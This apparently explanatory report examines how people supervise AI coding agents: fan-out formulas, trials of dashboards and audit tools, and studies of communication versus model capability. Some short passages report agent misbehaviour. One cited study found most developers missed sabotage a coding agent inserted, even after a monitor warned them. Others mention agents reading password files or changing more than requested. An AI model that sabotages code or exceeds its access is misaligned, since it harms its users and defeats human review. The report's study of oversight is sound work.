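Strong models may also be more useful when they work on their own. Thinking Machines Lab itself quotes another developer's model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks. That developer reported that the benefits were less clear when people worked with the model interactively, partly because some found it too slow, and that long autonomous runs brought out more of its coding ability.

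Staying with an agent also takes up the operator's time. In the earlier illustration, the engineer lost an average of 75 minutes per plan to serious errors in the agent's plans. An engineer who spends an hour watching and listening would have to catch four in five of those errors to break even. That share falls if the engineer can do other work and the interaction model speaks only when it needs a decision. Putting a fast model in front of a slow one might also address the complaint about speed, since the user would always have something responsive to talk to.

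Long sessions are difficult for the technology too. An hour of conversation contains 18,000 slices of input, and audio and video fill the context quickly. Thinking Machines Lab says its design handles short and medium sessions well, but very long ones still require careful context management. An instruction spoken in the first minute of a migration could therefore be lost by the end, much as a typed one can be during compaction. The system also needs a reliable connection and performs noticeably worse without one.

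The company argues that interactivity will improve with scale, but the larger models it has trained are still too slow to respond every 200 milliseconds. In May it said it planned to release larger ones later in the year, but the model it announced in November, Inkling 2 Small, is for long unattended work. According to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, the company trained it on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, and it doesn't support audio.

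## How many agents can one person supervise?

While one agent works unattended, its operator can start another. While the first agent migrates the invoices, the billing engineer might have a second repair the search page and a third write missing tests. Each extra agent gets more work under way but also competes for the engineer's attention.

### Fan-out

In research on controlling robots, "fan-out" means the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) estimates it from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to bring it back to that level.

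fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a coding agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the engineer can use those 12 minutes to help four other agents. Fan-out is therefore 12/3 + 1 = 5.

Interaction includes choosing which robot to help, finding out what has happened to it, deciding what it should do and turning that decision into an instruction. Olsen and Goodrich thought that recovering the context of each robot's task was probably the biggest limit on fan-out. If recovering context takes the engineer 2 minutes per agent, interaction time rises to 5 minutes and fan-out falls to 12/5 + 1 = 3.4.

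A longer neglect time doesn't always help. Slowing a robot down lets its operator ignore it for longer, but the robot may get less done. More elaborate instructions can take more time than they save. If a detailed specification lets the coding agent work for 24 minutes but takes 8 minutes to write, fan-out is four, compared with five in the first example.

Neglect time also depends on the operator. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) initially timed how long a robot could run before it stopped making progress, but this overestimated how long people left robots alone. Users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and gave shorter goals to robots they didn't trust. An agent that can work for an hour likewise raises fan-out only if its operator is willing to leave it alone. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation,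 also finds the older models too optimistic, and attributes this to variables that mix what a robot can do with how people behave.

### Waiting and unnoticed problems

With five agents, the engineer in the first example is busy every minute, and the arrangement works only if the agents need help one after another. If each agent instead needed help at random a fifth of the time, there would be a 33% chance at any moment that no agent needed the engineer and a 26% chance that two or more did.

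Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a vehicle spends waiting (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In a test of this, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. The drones spent some time waiting while the operator dealt with another drone, and much more time waiting because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention. Including both kinds of waiting reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software assisted the operator. In the billing example, if the engineer takes an average of four minutes to notice that an agent has stopped, fan-out falls from 3.4 to 12/9 + 1 = 2.3.

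Automation reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, and predicted capacity still fell by 36%. Another version was meant to direct operators' attention by highlighting busy periods in advance and suggesting schedule changes, but operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help. Only three people used each version, so comparisons between versions are tentative.

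Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. An engineer who kept to that limit could handle about 2.4 agents instead of 3.4, even without any waiting.

Even the revised formula doesn't account for errors that nobody notices. If the billing agent spends 12 minutes copying records and skipping invoices, those minutes count as successful neglect. Olsen and Goodrich describe the same problem in a robot that quickly gets closer to its target while driving into a dead end.

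### How many agents developers run

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* argued that as models improve, the constraint shifts from what agents can do to how easily people can direct and supervise many of them at once. OpenAI was promoting an app for managing agents, so it had a reason to emphasise this.

Developers who run agents in parallel report running fairly few at a time. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft's research organisation for *ParallelPilot*. Eight of them typically ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. One had a way to spread small, isolated problems across 20 cloud sessions. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Anthropic that he usually opens three or four sessions in auto mode and checks on them when he needs to. These accounts come from enthusiasts, so they don't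 establish what is typical among developers generally.

The people Long and colleagues interviewed usually started a second session because they were waiting for the first. They then had trouble keeping track of the sessions. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response. One person would return to a session and find it stuck. Another couldn't remember what they had told the agent in the first window.

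The work itself can also limit the number of agents. Eleven of the 14 divided tasks so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another. In the billing migration, an agent can't test the new queries properly until another has created the tables, so extra agents may just have to wait.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. Developers still stepped in when agents misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than requested.

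### A trial of parallel supervision

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a tool to reduce this burden. Before work starts, it identifies tasks that depend on each other or would change the same file. It then records each session and displays every agent's status on one dashboard, where an agent's card turns yellow and blinks when that agent needs an answer.

Sixteen developers each had 20 minutes to complete six coding tasks with the tool and 20 minutes to complete six others without it.

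| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents, out of 7 | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help, out of 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Success in redirecting agents, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |

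The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Participants kept up with more agents but didn't feel significantly more able to change what those agents did.

The trial also left out much of a supervisor's job. Participants didn't have to review or merge code, and the researchers only lightly checked that each task reported as complete matched an actual change. The trial therefore didn't measure how long a proper review of the extra tasks would take or how many errors it might find. The participants worked for the company that made the tool, and most were fairly new to running agents in parallel.

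### AgentGUI

Another tool is meant to help people understand more quickly what an agent has done. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source interface that displays agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. Opening a desk shows the agent's task, its files and an activity feed that separates reasoning, tool calls and results. A timeline shows how long the agent spent on each part of the work. The operator can interrupt with a message, edit the task or give it to a different model.

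Eight people used AgentGUI to answer questions about one agent's trace, and an ordinary dashboard to answer questions about another's. The questions covered what the agent had done, how it had spent its time, what it had produced and what had gone wrong. People took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one person's score of 50% accounts for part of that gap.

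If the engineer could recover context 38% faster, the two minutes per agent would become about 1 minute 14 seconds, and fan-out would rise from 3.4 to 3.8. But Zhao and colleagues didn't test this. Their participants examined one trace at a time, with guidance on where to find the answers, and didn't have to decide which of several running agents needed help. The group was also small and fairly homogeneous.

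AgentGUI can also have a second model audit an agent's work. This automated manager turns the task into a list of criteria, checks the trace and files against them, and tells the agent to continue if something is missing. In a preliminary test without human supervisors, agents had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient record. The researchers ran each of four small models 50 times.

| Size of the agent's model | Completion before the audit | Completion after one audit |
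|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 10% | 26% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

The audits used at most 1% of the total tokens (the units of text a model processes). But the scoring program checked only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were right. Some of the improvement may also come from having a second attempt. The 4-billion-parameter model improved the most, partly because it had tried to save files where the sandbox didn't allow it, and the audit flagged the missing files. A table that existed but listed too few invoices would be harder to catch.

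### Ways to divide attention

An operator supervising several agents has to decide which one to look at next. Existing designs direct the operator's attention in different ways, and each can hide something important.

| Design | What the operator looks at | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of all runs | The current state of every agent | An agent that is making steady progress on the wrong work |
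| Inbox of requests | Agents that ask for a decision | An agent that has a problem but doesn't ask |
| Summaries by another model | A short account of each run | Anything the second model misunderstands or leaves out |
| Review of finished work | The final code or document | Side effects elsewhere, and time lost to an early mistake |

An inbox saves the operator from searching through every run. Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer built a prototype that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to him or a colleague in Slack. But an inbox depends on the software choosing the right cases. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to a security system that shows a guard whichever camera detects the most movement. In a windstorm, the guard sees only waving trees. They also warn that when software selects the case, the person may take longer to recover context because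 they don't know why it was chosen. Each request in an inbox should therefore include the reason it was sent.

Summaries cut reading time, but the operator needs to be able to check the underlying evidence. ParallelPilot keeps a one-line summary, a longer account and the raw record of each session. Even so, one participant who preferred to work without it worried about giving up control and reported "not thinking as hard". Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with a warning from a monitor, 56% accepted the malicious code.

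Reviewing only finished work interrupts the operator least, but some actions leave no trace in the result. An agent might read a file of passwords and still write good code. People who review code carefully may not watch for such actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

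Review can also become the main limit on fan-out. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, an agent writing continuously for 12 minutes would produce at least 1,680 lines, which would take at least 42 minutes to read. If the engineer had to read all of it, fan-out would be at most 12/42 + 1, or about 1.3. Real agents spend much of their time on other tasks, such as running tests, but an engineer with several busy agents will probably have to leave some code unread.

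The engineer can safely leave more work unread when something else checks it. Nuro's overnight agents work on tasks with a measurable score, so they can test whether each change helps. One ran from 10 pm to 5 am and left three proposed code changes for an engineer to review in the morning. The billing engineer could automate the comparison of invoice counts and totals, and be alerted only when the two databases differ. That would catch the skipped invoices even while the engineer was busy with another agent.

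## Does communication matter more than model capability?

An engineer whose agent has lost some invoices can switch to a stronger model or change how they and the agent exchange information. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have both made arguments that favour the second option. The general claim is that reliable use depends more on communication between person and model than on the model's capability.

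### What a fair test needs

To test this, researchers would give the same people the same tasks and vary the model and the interaction design separately. The smallest such test has four conditions, pairing each of two models with each of two interaction designs. The figures in this example are invented and show the share of billing migrations that lose no records.

| Interaction design | Weaker model | Stronger model |
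|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 40% | 70% |
| Chat, an editable plan and automatic row counts | 65% | 80% |

For someone who has the weaker model and only chat, a better model adds 30 points and a better design adds 25. Once either improvement is in place, the other adds less. The ranking also depends on which models and designs the researchers compare. Comparing two models released five years apart would make capability look more important, and comparing a good design with a terrible one would do the same for communication.

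None of the studies below covers all four conditions. The closest vary either the model or how a person's requirements reach it, but not both. Others observe people who chose their own way of working, so they can't separate causes. Magentic-UI's evaluation mixed the two factors because one of its simulated users ran on a stronger model than the agents it helped. But experiments that vary only the design, such as Hossain and colleagues' test of permission prompts, show that design can matter a lot.

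### The Oxford medical trial

The most striking evidence that communication matters comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised trial. The researchers, mostly at Oxford, gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema.

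Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants got help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the web or relied on what they knew.

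| | Models given the full scenario | People using the models | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Significantly better than people using the models |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | No significant difference from people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models. If a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

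Accuracy fell at two stages of the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, a drop of roughly 26 percentage points. Accuracy fell by at least another 34 points between the model's suggestions and the person's final answer. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. People then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

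Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the transcripts. In 16, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made some mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Different problems held people back in the two tasks. The models almost always named a relevant condition when they had the whole scenario, so communication was the main constraint in that task. In the other task, the models chose the wrong action in 44% of cases even with the whole scenario, and the error rate was at least 12 percentage points higher when people worked with them. The models' own errors were therefore the larger problem in that task. Yet a better model didn't measurably help its users.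 Alone, GPT-4o chose the right action 65% of the time and Llama 3 49%, but people using either model did no better than the control group.

The comparison is a little unfair to the participants because an answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition. That favours longer lists, and people wrote short ones. They were also imagining the symptoms. Everyone who used a model had an ordinary chat window, so the trial can't show that a different design would have closed the gap.

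The models are also old, since the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit. In the trial, benchmark scores predicted users' results poorly. A model could score above 80% on exam questions about a topic while under 20% of its users gave the right answer.

The researchers repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Studies with simulated users may therefore miss many communication problems.

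### Three sizes of assistant

*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2026) compared models of clearly different strength behind one interface, which the Oxford trial couldn't do. The 112 participants answered nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages, with a bonus for correct answers. They had the manual on one side of the screen and a chat assistant on the other. The assistant searched the manual for the five passages most similar to each message and passed them to a language model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters.

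People using the 3-billion-parameter model did significantly worse than those using the 8-billion or 70-billion models, and those two groups didn't differ significantly from each other. This suggests that a model has to be good enough for the task, and that extra capability beyond that adds less. But each group had fewer than 40 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Both larger models also used the same search results, which may have limited them equally.

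At every model size, people using an assistant did better than the same assistant given only the question. This is the reverse of the Oxford result, perhaps because the tasks differed. Participants in the manual-based tasks could paste the question into the chat unchanged, as they most commonly did, and check the reply against the manual. People in the Oxford medical trial had to decide which symptoms to mention and had no comparable way to check a diagnosis. However, Froma and colleagues didn't test people with only the manual, so some of the improvement may come from reading it.

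Having the evidence on screen didn't always help. One question asked how long a plane takes to turn around at the standard rate. The assistant often gave the time for a full circle, and people often copied it even when the text included "360 degrees". People also didn't notice how weak the smallest model was, giving it an overall rating of 7.0, close to the 7.7 they gave the largest.

### Requirements that arrive in pieces

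Another way to isolate the effect of communication is to keep the model and the task the same and change only when the information arrives. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) splits complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one example, the task is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds the other facts one message at a time. A model that answers before it learns about the melting gets three hours instead of the correct five.

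Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including code and database queries, average performance was 90% when models received all the information at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. Performance fell even in conversations of just two turns. The size of the average drop is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives it as 39%, but going from 90% to 65% is a relative drop of 28%.

The paper separates a model's aptitude, how well it does in its best runs, from its unreliability, the gap between its best and worst runs. Longer conversations mostly hurt reliability. When models received the full instruction, the more capable ones were also more reliable, but in the longer conversations every model was very unreliable, however capable it was. The models tended to guess the missing details, offer a full solution too early, and keep it even when new information contradicted it.

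A language model played the user, and the researchers didn't warn the tested models that more information was coming. Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse, because their simulated user could always supply everything the task required. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest were Gemini 2.5 Pro and its contemporaries. If the effect persists, an operator who has worked out the requirements over several messages could get better results by starting a new session and putting them all in one message.

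Whether communication or capability is to blame here depends partly on how each is defined. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cause is a gap between what the user means and what the model infers, not a lack of ability, and reports a method that significantly reduces the drop across several models. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) cites other attempted remedies, including resetting the conversation and training models with rewards for abstaining as well as for accuracy. But waiting for missing details or asking about them is itself an ability, which some models lack and developers can train.

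### Training a model to collaborate

The usual training method rewards each reply on its own, so a model learns to answer immediately even when a question would help more. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply for the conversation it leads to. Another model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The researchers then score the whole conversation:

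reward = task success − penalty for length + rating for interactivity

The reward for a reply is the average score of the conversations that could follow it. If a user wants help with an article, a complete draft might look good at once but lead to three rounds of corrections. The training favours asking about tone first, because the question takes one turn and avoids those corrections.

The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and tested it with simulated users. The middle column shows results for the original model when it was instructed to ask follow-up and clarifying questions.

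| Task | Original model | Original model told to ask | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Similarity to the intended document, out of 100 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is an average of relative improvements over the middle column. In maths, the absolute gain is four percentage points. The trained model still failed on more than 80% of the problems, so better conversation didn't make up for its weak mathematics. Wu and colleagues didn't compare the trained model with one that received each task in full, so their results don't show how much of the drop found by Laban and Hayashi such training could recover.

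In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model also raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

### Expertise in Claude Code sessions

The experiments so far mostly involve short conversations. For longer work with an agent, the largest source is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The study used a model to list the important decisions in each session and classify who had made them. People made most of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. In the billing migration, the rule that no invoice may go missing is a planning decision, while the details of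 the copying script are execution decisions.

The model also rated each person's expertise at the task on a five-level scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong.

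Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or above. A session counted as a verified success if the model classified it as successful and there was at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A person's job mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

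These figures fit the idea that what a person can tell an agent affects the result, but they don't establish it, because expertise wasn't randomly assigned. Although Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and broad type of occupation, experts may still have chosen more feasible tasks or had tidier projects.

The ratings of expertise and success also come from the same transcripts. If a session goes well for some other reason, Claude has less reason to correct the user, who may then look more expert. A user's explicit confirmation also counts towards verified success, and some people may confirm more often than others. Anthropic couldn't check whether anyone later used the code.

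Expertise is also different from communication. The accountant succeeds partly by giving clear instructions but mainly by knowing the rules. A better interface could help a novice see what the agent did, but the novice might still not know whether it was right. One prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions and one from a novice to about five, so experts seem to get more from each message. Even so, in Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy, people who had used Claude Code more interrupted it more often.

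### What extra interaction buys

If communication were always the constraint, more of it should improve the result. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, tested this by comparing the quality of people's finished work with the effort of the conversation behind it. They measure the effort in tokens:

interaction cost = tokens the user writes + 0.5 × tokens the agent writes

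The agent's tokens count half as much as the person's because people read faster than they write. Among the travel plans in the highest quality group, the weighted token total ranged from 854 to 60,324, a seventyfold difference. Some people had to read and write far more than others to get an equally good plan.

More conversation went with better results on some tasks and worse results on others. The correlation between the amount of conversation and the quality of the result was 0.55 when people wrote a survey of related research and −0.48 when they charted a dataset. The long charting sessions may have gone badly because of the interaction, or people may have kept talking because the work was going badly. When charting sessions produced results of equal quality, people were more confident after more conversation.

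Imai and colleagues score a session's productivity as its quality minus its cost, both measured relative to other sessions on the same task. In the most productive quarter of sessions, 44% of the agent's turns contained a probing question, compared with 27% in the least productive quarter. Both groups averaged 1.81 such questions per session, so the share was higher only because productive sessions had fewer turns, which partly follows from how productivity is defined. Agents in productive sessions also asked more in the first 30% of the conversation, which is consistent with the advantage of asking early. Showing that early questions cause higher productivity would require an experiment that varies when the agent asks.

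In *From Tasks to Turns*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) studied single instructions from 85 real sessions. They let an agent finish the task alone, both from just before a person's instruction and from just after the work that followed it. In 506 valid comparisons, the final quality was the same in 80.8%, better from the later point in 9.7% and worse in 9.5%.

Most instructions made no visible difference to whether the agent eventually succeeded. They didn't reliably save work either. When quality was equal, starting from the later point took the agent over 20% fewer tokens in 27% of comparisons and over 20% more in 31%. The measurement is rough because the interval also contains the agent's own work, and pass-or-fail scoring can miss smaller improvements. An average is also a poor guide to the value of rare but important instructions, such as one that stops an agent from deleting a database.

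The same researchers had a model imitate an expert and an ordinary user guiding agents. On command-line tasks, agents succeeded 81% of the time with expert-style guidance and 71% with ordinary guidance. On code repairs and maths problems, success was at or near 100% with both, so better guidance could add little. Guided runs on the code repairs used about twice as many tokens as runs where the agent worked alone.

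### The case for a stronger model

A more capable model should make fewer mistakes for a person to find and correct. Some of the Claude Code data is consistent with this. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Success rates rose for people in software occupations and for others, and the gap between the two groups stayed the same. But Anthropic doesn't attribute these changes to better models, and users may have become more skilled or moved to different work.

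Zou and colleagues' test of mid-task corrections provides firmer evidence that a clear message is of little use if the model can't act on it. Given the same corrections, the strongest model completed more than twice as many tasks as the weakest.

Stronger models may also be better at judging when they need a person. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the team won when either figure reached the exit. On each turn, the model could move its own figure or give the move to the person, with or without a suggested direction. The model had a map of the whole maze, but the person could see only the area around their figure. The table shows how often each model solved a maze alone and how often it gave the first move to the person.

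| Model | Solved alone | First move to the person when their route was shorter | First move to the person when the routes were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 82.5% | 0% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 77.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 82.5% | 0% |
| Command R | 22% | 42.5% | 55% |

The three strong models mostly involved the person when doing so would save moves, while Command R involved the person more often when it made no difference. Teams with GPT-5.6 Sol or Qwen finished every maze, but teams with Command R finished only 45% even when the person started closer to the exit. The person could ignore a suggested direction but couldn't move without the model's permission, so they had little power to make up for a weak model. Li and colleagues tested only four models, and four of the researchers played the human part, so the results are only suggestive.

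On some tasks, a strong model may do best without a human partner. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better on diagnosis problems than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That task needs unusually little communication because the goal is exact and a program can check every step.

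### When each is the constraint

An operator can check whether a model is failing for lack of information or lack of ability by giving it everything it needs in one message and seeing whether it succeeds. Trinh and colleagues' tests with hidden requirements allow this comparison on a large scale. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask for the hidden requirements, about 85% of its failures on database tasks came from missing information, since it rarely failed when given everything at the start. On software tasks, the model's own limits accounted for about a third of the failures. These proportions would be different in ordinary work, where fewer tasks depend on asking.

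Capability is the limiting factor when the model fails despite complete instructions, as with CollabLLM's maths problems or Command R's mazes. In such cases, more conversation mostly adds work, unless the person can do the difficult part. Capability also matters more than communication when the goal is exact and a program can check the result, because the person then has little to add.

Communication limits the result when the model can do the task but the operator has a fact it needs or can't tell whether its answer is right. Both problems occurred in the Oxford trial. A better model can reduce the first problem by asking for the fact or finding it in the files, but it can't find a preference that nobody has written down. A better model can also make the second problem harder to notice if its mistakes become rarer and more plausible.

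Communication probably matters more than model capability for many tasks that current agents can already do, but not for every task. As models improve, they should fail less often because they lack capability. Missing information could then cause a larger share of the remaining failures, even if there are fewer failures overall.

The billing engineer could run the test on a copy of the old database, giving a fresh agent the same request plus one sentence saying that invoices with invalid dates are real and must be kept with an empty date. If the agent copies every invoice, the original problem was communication. If it still loses some, the engineer needs a stronger model or an ordinary migration program.
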